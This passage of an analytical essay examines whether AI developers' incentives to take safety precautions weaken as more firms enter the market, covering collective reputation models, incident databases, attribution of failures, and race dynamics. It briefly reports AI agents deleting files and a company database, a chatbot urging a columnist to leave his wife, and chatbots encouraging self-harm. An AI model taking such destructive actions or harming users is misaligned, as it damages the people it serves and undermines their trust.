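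An equal split of the loss is unrealistic. If firms instead share it in proportion to their sales, a firm with at least 30% of the market takes precautions even when nobody can trace an incident to the firm that caused it. On Menlo's figures for business spending through APIs, Anthropic and OpenAI would meet that threshold and Google would not. Adding fifty tiny developers would not change this. The two leaders would protect the industry's reputation, and the other firms would benefit without taking precautions themselves. But the leaders' precautions would not prevent incidents at the small developers.

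The example also assumes that an incident does a fixed total amount of damage, which is divided among the firms, so each firm's share shrinks as the number of firms grows. Baniak and Grajzl instead assume that an accident causes every firm the same loss, however many firms there are. They also assume that each further accident does more harm than the one before, because after a crisis people watch the industry more closely and react more strongly to minor events.

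In their model, a firm either pays for a precaution that rules out an accident or risks one. All firms take the precaution if the industry-wide penalty is strong enough, and none do if it is weak enough. In between, some firms take it and others don't, even though the firms are identical.

Suppose again that care costs 3 and that a careless firm has a 0.1 chance of an accident, with no legal liability. The first accident costs every firm 20, and each further accident costs every firm 8 more than the one before. If all its rivals are careful, a firm that takes care avoids an expected loss of only 2, which is less than care costs. Each careless rival raises that expected loss by 0.08, because the firm's own accident is more likely to add to others. Once thirteen firms are careless, the next one finds care worthwhile. An industry of ten therefore has no careful firms, an industry of twenty has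 seven, and an industry of fifty has thirty-seven. Every firm added beyond the thirteenth is careful, which is the opposite of what Winfree and McCluskey found.

For AI, whether each firm's loss shrinks as the number of firms grows depends on the form the shared loss takes. If a scandal leads customers to spend less on AI, the total loss is limited by the size of the market, and each firm's share shrinks as more firms divide that market. If it leads to a law that makes every developer pay for the same tests and paperwork, each firm's cost is the same however many developers there are. Baniak and Grajzl's assumption fits the second case better. Even then, a very small developer can avoid most of the cost by closing down, so it can't lose much more than the firm is worth.

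In this model, concern for the industry's reputation can make firms take too much care, by pushing them to pay for precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. But when the law makes firms pay too little for the harm they cause, the same concern can supply the missing incentive to take care.

### When sharing a name helps

A small firm selling under its own name may take little care because outsiders have too little evidence to tell whether its good results come from care or luck. *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) shows that such firms can have more reason to invest in quality if they sell under a joint name.

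In their numerical example, a capable firm that invests makes a good product 95% of the time, and any other firm does so 40% of the time. A good product is worth 1 to a buyer, and investing costs 0.14. Buyers see one past result for each firm. A capable firm on its own gains only about 0.12 by investing, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't invest. In a group of three capable firms, buyers see three results, which makes a good record more convincing, and each member gains 0.19. Firms in groups of two to five invest. In bigger groups, each member's results affect the joint record too little to justify the cost, so members free-ride. Small firms in groups of two to five therefore get some of the advantage that Klerman found in large firms, without merging.

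If the group can check its members and expel those who don't invest, there is no free-riding and a bigger group is always better. Size also does no harm if a firm that invests never fails, because then a single bad product proves that the group isn't investing. Neither condition holds for AI as a whole, because developers cannot expel each other from the industry and even careful ones release models that sometimes misbehave. The firms in the example also pick capable partners, whereas anyone can start an AI company.

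Fishman and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Gabriele Lünser in which more sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when buyers knew only the record of the seller they bought from. However, average quality fell as the number of sellers grew.

*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017; journal version 2019) finds a different advantage. It addresses the puzzle behind Hörner's model, that a firm with an excellent reputation has little reason to keep working for it. Two firms serve customers who remember only the last two results. In the main version of the model, only a capable firm that invests can produce a good result. If a firm sells under its own name, one good result proves that it is capable. A second proves nothing more, so the firm has little reason to keep investing. If the two firms share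 a name, a good result shows customers that at least one of them is capable, but not which one. Another good result still raises the price customers will pay, so both firms still have a reason to invest.

The disadvantage comes later, because each firm can expect its partner's good results to protect the joint name's reputation. Sharing a name therefore works best for impatient firms. When customers are almost sure from the start that both firms are capable, a joint name gives a stronger incentive than separate names if the firms value the next period's profit at less than half of this period's. Adding more firms narrows the range in which sharing a name helps.

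Many AI developers are probably impatient, since they have to impress investors before their money runs out. But the version in which a good result proves competence fits safety poorly, because a careless developer can go a long time without a public disaster. Neeman and colleagues also analyse the reverse case, in which a firm that invests never fails and a bad result proves incompetence. This is somewhat closer to AI safety, and there a shared name helps impatient firms when customers initially doubt them. Impatience still reduces the incentive to take care whether firms have individual names or a shared one, but the reduction is smaller with a shared name.

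The model in *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) may be the most useful of these for AI because it has two kinds of firm. A "global" player is active in every market, and a "local" player in only one. The product in each market is good only if both make an effort. An AI provider whose model runs in many deployers' products is in much the same position as a franchisor such as Burger King, which Nocke and Strausz mention as an example.

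Suppose a provider has ten deployers, and each deployer's customers get a bad report 10% of the time if both the provider and the deployer took care, and 50% of the time if either did not. If every product has a separate name and customers leave after one bad report, they punish careful firms 10% of the time. If all ten products carry the provider's name and customers leave only when at least four of the ten reports are bad, they punish a careful provider 1.3% of the time and a provider that was careless about the model 83% of the time. Pooling the reports makes it much easier to tell a careless provider from an unlucky one.

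The shared name also weakens each deployer's incentive to take care. If only one of the ten skimps, the chance of punishment rises from 1.3% to 3.1%, compared with a rise from 10% to 50% under a separate name. Nocke and Strausz show that a joint name can still be better than separate ones if the local players get more than their proportional share of the revenue, which gives them more to lose. The firms must also be patient enough, and their degree of patience limits how many products can share a name. If all the players are local, separate names are best.

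This is a reason for products to display the name of the model they use. Displaying it doesn't help the reputation of "AI" in general, because no developer contributes to every model. In Nocke and Strausz's terms, the developers are all local players, and in that case a joint name does only harm.

### Is "AI" a shared name?

Fleckinger lists conditions under which buyers judge makers by their average. The maker's identity may get lost in the retail chain, people may buy too rarely to learn from experience, or they may be unable to remember and compare many makers' records. Each condition holds in part of the AI market. A bank's customers may not know whose model answers their questions. The victim of a fake intimate image often can't find out which system made it. Hardly anyone could keep track of how 85 developers have behaved.

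People can also blame a whole industry when they know which company was at fault. They may think the technology is the problem, and with AI they would have some grounds for this. Developers train similar models by similar methods, so a failure in one model is some evidence about the others. Some penalties also inherently affect the whole industry. A legislature usually writes rules for all developers, and a town that has turned against AI would probably reject a data centre whichever company owned it.

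Blame can also spread between sellers on a marketplace. Neeman and colleagues cite a study by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, which found that buyers who had a bad experience with one seller on a platform such as eBay became less likely to use the platform again, so blameless sellers lost business too. The same could happen on a marketplace for AI models, although software developers who choose a model by name are probably better at assigning blame than people buying second-hand goods.

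The strength of a shared penalty may depend on how many firms are in the industry. Baniak and Grajzl draw on research by King and colleagues, who argued that a concentrated industry can use its market power to resist public pressure. If so, an AI industry with more firms might find a boycott harder to withstand, which would partly offset each firm's smaller share of the loss. King and colleagues also suggested that industries early in the supply chain are less exposed because the public sees less of them. That would protect developers whose models reach the public only through deployers.

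AI developers share at most part of their reputation, because the leading ones are famous. People knew, for example, that Gemini was Google's. *Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) models a similar case, in which inspectors or certifiers identify some of the good products and buyers judge the rest by the group they belong to. The public probably judges a handful of AI companies by their own records and the rest as a group.

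A leading provider stands to lose a lot from its own failures, and it also bears a large share of any damage to the industry. A small developer whose model runs under another company's brand has very little to lose in either way. Its failures can still hurt the leaders, who could respond by policing the small developers or by persuading the public that the leaders are a different sort of company. Persuading the public takes fewer resources, but if it works, the small developers' reputation gets worse and, like the members of Tirole's distrusted group, they have even less to gain from being careful.

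## Whether anyone notices a failure and can name its maker

A failure hurts a developer's own reputation only if somebody notices it (n in the formula) and can trace it to that developer (a). The shared reputation can suffer once somebody notices the failure, even if nobody can trace it, because people can turn against AI without knowing whose model went wrong.

### Competing for attention

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting heavily and ignored the storm, and its victims got no relief from the American government. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. The American ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which released aid.

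*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether this happens regularly, using 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10% of them, and the government's disaster office sent relief to 19%. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so a simple comparison can't show that coverage causes relief. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at how much other news there was, which doesn't depend on how badly a foreign country needs help. They measured this by whether the disaster fell during the Olympic Games and by how many minutes the networks gave to their top three stories over the next 40 days.

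When the top three news stories took up 2.4 more minutes, the chance that the networks covered a disaster fell by about 4 percentage points, and the chance that it received relief fell by 3. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of relief. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 points on average. For disasters that the networks would cover only on a slow news day, their estimate is around 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

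An AI failure that killed hundreds of people would presumably make the news regardless of what else was happening. Limited attention matters more for less serious failures, such as a chatbot giving a few people dangerous advice. If more providers mean more failures of this kind, each might get less coverage.

However, the disasters in this study were competing with unrelated news, whereas a new AI provider adds more stories of the same kind. Eisensee and Strömberg also looked for "disaster fatigue" and found the opposite. The networks were around 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. The study does not show whether this would still hold after fifty similar disasters in a year.

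Car recalls are a closer parallel, because the stories are alike and the firms are rivals. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee and colleagues) analysed 3,117 American recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. A cluster starts with a recall after about 16 days without any. On average it lasts 34 days and includes 7.6 further recalls. The fall in the share price was up to 67% larger for the first recall in a cluster than for later ones, and it was larger the longer it had been since the last cluster.

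Suppose the same applies to AI, and each provider has one newsworthy failure a year at a random time. With five providers, about 80% of failures come after at least 16 quiet days. With fifty, only 11% do. If the first failure in a cluster costs its maker $100 million and each later one costs $60 million, the average cost falls from $92 million to $64 million. Adding more providers can't lower it much further, because later failures cost $60 million each. This calculation probably overstates the drop, since the 67% gap between first and later recalls was the highest estimate, and the discount for later recalls faded as a cluster went on.

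That discount may also have causes other than limited attention. The first recall may warn investors about a part that several manufacturers use, making the later recalls less surprising. Manufacturers also have some control over when they announce a recall, and one with bad news may wait for a rival to go first. An AI developer can do the same with a problem it discovers itself, but not with a conversation a user has already posted online.

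### More people watching

A bigger industry also attracts more journalists and researchers, which could raise n. Some of them contribute to the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes a search of news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe that found scams from 2023 and 2024 that were missing from the database.

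But few people do this work. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors came across an article and passed it on.

A run of similar incidents can attract news coverage. In the previous roundup, Atherton argued that fraud using deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings of real people, had become a standard criminal business. The Guardian then drew on the database's analysis to report that such fraud had reached "industrial scale". One fake advertisement for a joint cream would hardly have attracted that attention. Coverage like this makes people more aware of deepfake fraud in general, but they don't learn from it whose software made any particular fake.

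The company responsible for a failure may know about it long before outsiders do, but it has good reason to keep quiet. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that a written account of what went wrong can become evidence in a lawsuit. He founded the database and says that, eight years on, companies have not contributed to it as he had hoped.

### Is the public noticing a smaller share?

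The number of recorded incidents is rising. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The database added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, though some of these describe older events. Totals for past years keep changing as older events are added, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

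The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to scan the news in many languages. It held about 14,500 incidents and "hazards" (events that could have led to harm) in spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and about 19,000 by mid-November. Some are duplicates, because the software can treat articles about the same event as separate events if they were published more than four days apart.

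These totals cannot show whether n is rising or falling, because nobody knows how many failures there were. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count can grow because people report more, because they use AI more, or because each use does more harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but each incident may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper puts much more weight on the second bias.

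AI use has grown faster than the number of recorded incidents. Traffic on OpenRouter's marketplace, measured in tokens, rose about 46-fold in a year, while the AI Incident Database added only about a third more entries per quarter in the summer than in the winter. Tokens are a poor measure of the opportunities for harm, since a software agent can use millions of them on one harmless task. Even so, unless models have become far more reliable, the share of failures that gets recorded will have fallen.

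A study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much the records can miss. They asked how often chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who came to them for support. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six entries described individual people and three described safety tests, so nearly all of the estimated total must come from the other three, which summarised wider patterns. One of those three relied on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

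Diffuse harm is especially easy to miss. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents since 2016. They checked 1,901 of these against the reports companies file with the American securities regulator, where they must list risks that matter to investors. Companies had mentioned the relevant type of risk, either before the incident or in their next report, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

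Companies apparently don't expect harm that is spread across the public to do them much financial damage, although they may have left out risks that worry them. Companies themselves reported on fewer than 2% of the incidents.

### Where the maker's name drops out

Even a failure that makes the news may not hurt the developer. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, and a travel agency rents access to it from a host. The agency uses it to build a booking assistant called Penny. Penny tells a customer with a severe nut allergy that a hotel's kitchen is safe, and the customer ends up in hospital.

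The customer knows only Penny and the travel agency. The agency knows which model it ordered, though it may have to search its records if it uses a service that picks a model automatically for each request. It also may not want to name the model, because people would then ask why it chose that one and how it tested it. The host knows which model it ran, but it may have compressed the model to save money, which can change the answers. The developer never saw the conversation and can reasonably say that the host's changes or the agency's instructions may have caused the mistake.

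If there is a 90% chance that the customer's complaint identifies the product, a 50% chance that the agency names its host and model, and an 80% chance that the host can confirm which version it ran, the developer is identified only 36% of the time. If the customer had used the developer's own chatbot, the chance would have been 90%, because only the first step would have mattered.

| How the model reaches the user | Name the user sees | Who else can usually identify the developer |
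|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | The developer's or its chatbot's | Nobody else is needed |
| A closed model inside another company's product | The deployer's | The deployer and the developer |
| An open-weight model on a host's computers | The deployer's | The deployer and the host |
| An open-weight model on a criminal's own computer | None | Only the criminal |

A closed model's output is easier to trace, because the developer runs the model and can keep records of what it produced. Anybody can retrain an open-weight model and publish the result under a new name, which adds a step to tracing its output back to the original developer. If a scammer runs such a model at home to make a fake video, the victim has only the video, and no company has a record of how the scammer made it.

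The number of providers matters most in that last case. If only two companies can make a video that convincing, people can guess where it came from and will suspect both, but if fifty can, an unsigned video gives people little reason to suspect any one of them.

A developer with a clear lead can't hide in this way, because nobody else could have built the model that failed. But open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a failure that at first only one or two companies' models could have caused could soon come from a model that anyone can download.

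### What the databases show about names

The AI Incident Database has placeholders for makers that nobody can identify. One, *Video generation technology developers*, is listed as the "developer" behind certain incidents. Another, "Unknown generative AI tools", includes a fake video of Guernsey's chief minister promoting a nonexistent investment.

When people misuse AI deliberately, reports often don't identify the organisation behind the system. Allmendinger and colleagues classed 3,828 of their 9,001 incidents as misuse or the work of malicious actors. In 1,706 of these (45%), they could find no company or other organisation that had supplied or deployed the system. Fake advertisements and other consumer scams were the largest group in Atherton's spring roundup, with 22 of the 109 new entries. Atherton names many of the celebrities and doctors whom the scammers impersonated, but none of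 the tools the scammers used.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found in an earlier count that the AI Incident Database listed the deployer as "unknown" in only 4% of incidents. But an entry that lists a deployer may still not identify any company, because the database can list criminals as deployers when they use or exploit an AI system.

Accidents are easier to trace when the model's developer also makes the product. Atherton's roundup includes several AI agents that deleted things they shouldn't have. When Claude Code and Google Antigravity did so, the product's name was enough to identify Anthropic or Google as the developer. In another case, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database. Cursor can run models from several developers, and the roundup does not name the one involved.

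Allmendinger and colleagues come closest to measuring this problem. They normally counted only the companies that supplied or deployed the complete system. When they also counted companies that had supplied a component, such as the model inside another firm's product, they gained only 53 incidents beyond the original 1,901. This figure is a minimum because it leaves out developers that did not file reports with the regulator and incidents already in the sample because of another company. Still, it is very low for an industry in which so many products run on another company's model.

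### The same few companies

When the databases name a company, it is often a famous one. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft were involved in 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with company reports. Those incidents make up about 16% of the full set of 9,001. The sample includes only companies that file with the American regulator, so it favours large American firms. Among companies outside the sample, OpenAI had the most incidents, followed by TikTok, Anthropic and X. Alphabet was the only company in the sample with more incidents than OpenAI.

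Large companies have more users and so presumably more failures, but they also get more coverage for the same failure. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that the AI Incident Database depends on the media, which prefer surprising or controversial stories. Contributors submit only a small fraction of those stories, nearly all in English. According to Mengesha and colleagues, if an American chatbot produces something shocking that goes viral, the incident will very likely enter a database. They say that if a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world penalises people for their postcode, it probably won't, because no single victim can afford to pursue the case and no journalist hears about it.

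MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports. Sorting makes the reports easier to analyse but does not add incidents that nobody submitted. To tell whether a company appears in many reports because it is well known or because it is careless, researchers would need to know how often people use each company's models, and most developers do not publish this in enough detail.

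This bias makes it harder to tell which companies are careless, but it is also evidence about reputational pressure, because the attention that puts a famous company in a database also exposes its failures to customers and investors. Suppose people notice half of a well-known chatbot's failures and can name the developer in 90% of those cases. Then 45% of the failures can hurt the developer's reputation. If people notice 5% of an obscure open-weight model's failures and can name the developer in 20% of those cases, only 1% can. To face the same pressure as the famous company, the obscure developer would have to lose 45 times as much from each failure traced to it, and it usually has far less to lose.

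If these invented figures are roughly right, adding fifty obscure developers barely changes the pressure on the famous one. It mainly adds models whose failures do almost no harm to their makers' reputations. A developer usually becomes better known as it gains users, so the pressure on it can increase. This takes longer when most of those users see only a deployer's brand.

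## Why more developers may take less care even if reputation holds

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that AI companies might cut corners even if they all preferred a slower, safer industry, because a company that takes care alone can lose its lead to a less careful one. They called this a collective action problem, which companies can solve only if each expects the others to take care too.

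The race effect is the fall in care that occurs when developers compete for the prize of being first. It does not depend on what outsiders notice or whom they blame. A firm whose every failure is widely reported may still skip a month of tests if the delay would let a rival take the market. Adding developers can intensify the race as well as weaken reputational pressure, so a fall in care in a crowded market does not by itself show which of the two caused it.

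### Splitting the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in a disaster for everybody but delays its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once it arrives.

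A much simpler example gives similar results. Suppose N equally rich firms each choose what share of their resources to spend on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed. If the winner spent 30% of its resources on speed, there is a 30% chance that its system causes a catastrophe, and so on for other percentages. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 100. A catastrophe costs every firm 100, including any that dropped out of the race. If each firm does what is best for itself, it spends this share on speed:

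speed share = (N − 1)/(3N − 1)

The last column of the table adds a penalty of 100 that only the firm responsible for the catastrophe pays.

| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of the race to each firm | Chance of catastrophe with the extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 15.4% |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | 17.4% |
| 10 | 31% | −24 | 18.8% |
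| 50 | 33% | −32 | 19.8% |

The extra penalty works like a reputational loss that never weakens, since outsiders always identify the firm responsible and punish it by the same amount. It makes firms more careful however many there are, but the chance of catastrophe still rises by half as the field grows from two firms to ten.

With more than three firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI, but they race anyway. With four firms, each can expect to lose 9 if it stays in the race and 27 if it drops out while the others carry on as before. A firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe but would have no chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which this happens in their own model. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate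 and hope to be the one that wins".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument about when to deploy. If a catastrophe would hurt all competitors equally, the harm counts as much against waiting as against deploying now, so it cancels out, and even a worse catastrophe deters nobody. In the example above, the shared loss likewise doesn't affect a firm's decision to stay in the race, but it does affect how much the firm spends on safety. A reputational loss doesn't cancel out, because it falls only on the company responsible, so it can help deter failures that the company and its customers would survive. But a catastrophe bad enough to destroy the market would leave no customers to punish anyone.

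The result on crowding depends on firms sharing a fixed pool of resources. A new developer often brings its own investors' money, though it may compete with the others for chips and researchers. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes disaster less likely when there are few firms, but more likely when there are more than the critical number.

The relevant number of developers is also much smaller than the 85 counted on OpenRouter, because few of them have a realistic chance of building AGI first. One more company with a frontier model could affect this race far more than another fifty makers of small open-weight models.

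### Launch now or test first?

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a new AI system and do not know whether it is safe. Each firm can launch now or spend a period testing first. Launching reveals whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. Testing catches some or all unsafe systems before launch. A firm that launches a safe system before its rival keeps more than half the market after the rival launches.

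Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100 million in profit per period. An unsafe system costs its maker $1 billion if that firm has the market to itself, or half that if the firms share the market equally. Each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, and tests catch every unsafe one. A firm with a head start keeps 70% of the market. Under these assumptions, launching without tests loses money on average in the first period, so the two firms together do best by waiting. The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

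| | Rival tests first | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Firm launches now | 55.7 | 44.5 |

Each firm earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch untested systems and earn $44.5 million each, instead of $49.5 million. This happens even though a failure costs the firm that causes it $1 billion, which can include lost custom as well as compensation. If the loss were above about $1.22 billion, neither firm would launch early, whatever it expected the other to do.

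If the head start were worth only 60% of the market, each firm would launch early only if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". Both firms would wait if each trusted the other to wait.

Premature launches also become more likely when the two systems tend to have the same flaws. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so each firm expects to compete with a working product later and has more to gain from a head start. Developers who train similar models by similar methods may therefore race harder. This is separate from the effect of similar products on prices that Chen and Hua described.

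Competition can also delay launches. Suppose there is a 12% chance that both firms' systems are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, and a head start is worth only 55% of the market. If one firm launches first, the other learns for certain whether its own system is safe. The first firm can expect $16.4 million and the one that waits can expect $39.6 million. If both test first, they get $22.4 million each. So neither wants to launch first, although they would earn more in total if one did.

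Choi and colleagues count this as a distortion because it lowers the firms' joint profit, but it may benefit bystanders. In the example, the chance of an accident is 12% if one firm launches without testing and about 4% if both test first.

The model has only two firms, so it can't show what adding more would change. With more firms, each would have more rivals to beat to market, but also more launches to learn from.

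### How large is the prize for being first?

Both models produce a race only if being first brings some advantage, and it is unclear how big that advantage is in AI. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that late entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can build on the pioneers' research and know more about what customers want. The recent market somewhat supports this, since the leaders change places quickly and open-weight models are close behind.

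Choi and colleagues list several reasons to expect a lasting advantage. A developer with more users gets more data for improving its model. Customers may find it hard to replace an AI agent that has learned their habits. And a developer with the best model can use it to speed up its research, which could turn a short lead into a long one. The effect on research probably matters most to the leading developers. A company that expects this effect has a reason to hurry even if being ahead today earns it little.

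How close rivals are in the race may matter more than how many there are. Askell and colleagues cite research on races with no finishing line, in which the further ahead a leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and holding back is harder when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

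### Less care without a race

Tsoy's model has no prize for being first, but the number of firms still affects how much they spend on safety. One provider decides how much safety training to give its AI model, then bargains with each deployer over a fee. Each deployer can add its own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents cost the deployers money through lost reputation or fines. The provider bears none of these losses and invests in safety only because deployers will pay more for a safer AI model.

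Competing deployers invest more in safety than would be best for industry profit, because part of what each one gains is business taken from the others. But each can still invest less as the number of deployers grows, because it sells less and so gains less from a safer product. Suppose their products are close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents that more data can prevent, and the provider contributes little. By Tsoy's formulas, each of ten deployers then chooses about 2.6 times as much safety training as would be best for industry profit, but only 62% of what it would choose with just one rival.

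The provider, by contrast, invests more in safety training when it serves more deployers, because that training improves all their products at once. With enough deployers, it may invest so much that they do no safety work of their own. As more deployers enter, the safety of the final product can therefore fall at first and rise later.

In an appendix, Tsoy argues that adding providers would leave investment unchanged. A rival provider gives deployers a better alternative, which lowers the fee, but deployers would still pay as much extra for a safer model. This argument assumes that switching providers is hard enough that competition doesn't push fees down to cost. It also seems to overlook that providers would have to split the deployers. If five providers each serve a fifth of them, each should invest less than a single provider serving them all, since it collects fees from fewer customers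 for the same work. Deployers would make up some of the difference. If they use an open-weight model instead, the product is generally less safe, because no provider earns a fee by improving the model.

Tsoy also finds that moving a given loss from the deployers to the provider changes the fees but not the spending on safety, because the two sides bargain over who ends up paying. If this is right, whether people blame anyone at all matters more than whether they blame the travel agency or the developer of its model. But the result holds only if deployers can tell how safe a model is, and often they probably can't. Tsoy's model also covers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

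### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a simple race. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Each game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

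The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players risked only their own earnings, so the game had no shared catastrophe.

With a 90% maximum and nine rounds, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99. If both play unsafe in every round, they can expect only about 7 each. So each player is strongly tempted to get slightly ahead, but both do far worse if they keep giving in to that temptation.

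From the second round on, participants played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare 60% with 90%, and found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They added the 10% group after seeing the early results. It differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict how they played.

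The rival's previous move was a better predictor. In the main regression, if a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised a 50% chance of playing unsafe next to about 65%. However, some pairs may be more reckless than others, which would make the two players' choices similar even if neither copied the other. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allowed for such differences between pairs, the same move raised a 50% chance to only about 57%, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

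The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. When the participant had just chosen unsafe development, the relationship reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

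The experiment shows that people often take risks in a race even when their own expected loss is high. It provides no evidence on whether adding competitors increases risk-taking, because each player had exactly one rival. It also left out reputation, since players had no customers to lose.

### Telling the two effects apart

If reputational pressure weakens as more developers enter the market, they should take less care to prevent visible failures, such as offensive pictures or deleted files. Their care about failures that nobody would trace to them should change little, because it never depended on reputation.

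If reputational pressure holds up while competition intensifies, developers would probably keep the filters that protect them from embarrassment. They would cut the slow tests for rare dangers, because outsiders can't easily check that testing.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes something close to this second pattern. It argues that competition should lead developers to spend heavily on preventing many types of accident, because a more reliable model is also a better product, but finds that they neglect catastrophic risks. It cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories fit the race effect, but they do not show that the same firms tested more thoroughly when they had fewer rivals.

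Other differences between the two effects should also be observable.

| What to look at | If reputational pressure has weakened | If the race has become fiercer |
|---|---|---|
| Which precautions developers cut | Any that cost money | Mainly those that delay a launch |
| Which developers cut them | Mainly obscure ones, even far behind the leaders | Those with close rivals, even famous ones |
| When they cut them | At any time | Before a launch, especially when a rival is about to release a model |
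| What makes them careful again | Publicity about whose model failed | A rival's delay, or a longer lead |

Following one famous developer over several launches would probably give the best evidence. Its failures attract attention every time, so the reputational pressure on it stays roughly constant while its distance from its nearest rival changes. If it spends fewer weeks on safety tests whenever a rival is close behind, the race is the more likely cause. Weak reputational pressure better explains why an obscure developer that is a year behind would still skip the tests.

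## What AI incidents have cost their makers

The examples so far have used invented figures for L, the loss a company suffers when people trace a failure to it. L is usually hard to estimate from real incidents, because OpenAI and xAI had no public share price when their worst incidents happened, and AI companies rarely say how many customers they lost after a scandal. But outsiders can see how quickly a company changed its product, how users and governments responded, and whether the company kept growing.

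### Microsoft and Google in a smaller field

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The day after the column appeared, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. Most of the coverage was about Microsoft, although the model came from OpenAI. Microsoft did not visibly lose users. In early March it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users for the first time.

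The pictures Gemini generated a year later did Google more harm. Alphabet's share price took about three weeks to recover, and Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate people for six months, until late August. The incident doesn't seem to have put users off for long. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm Apptopia that Gemini's share of the American chatbot market rose from 17.3% in January 2025 to 29.4% a year later.

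### ChatGPT's flattery

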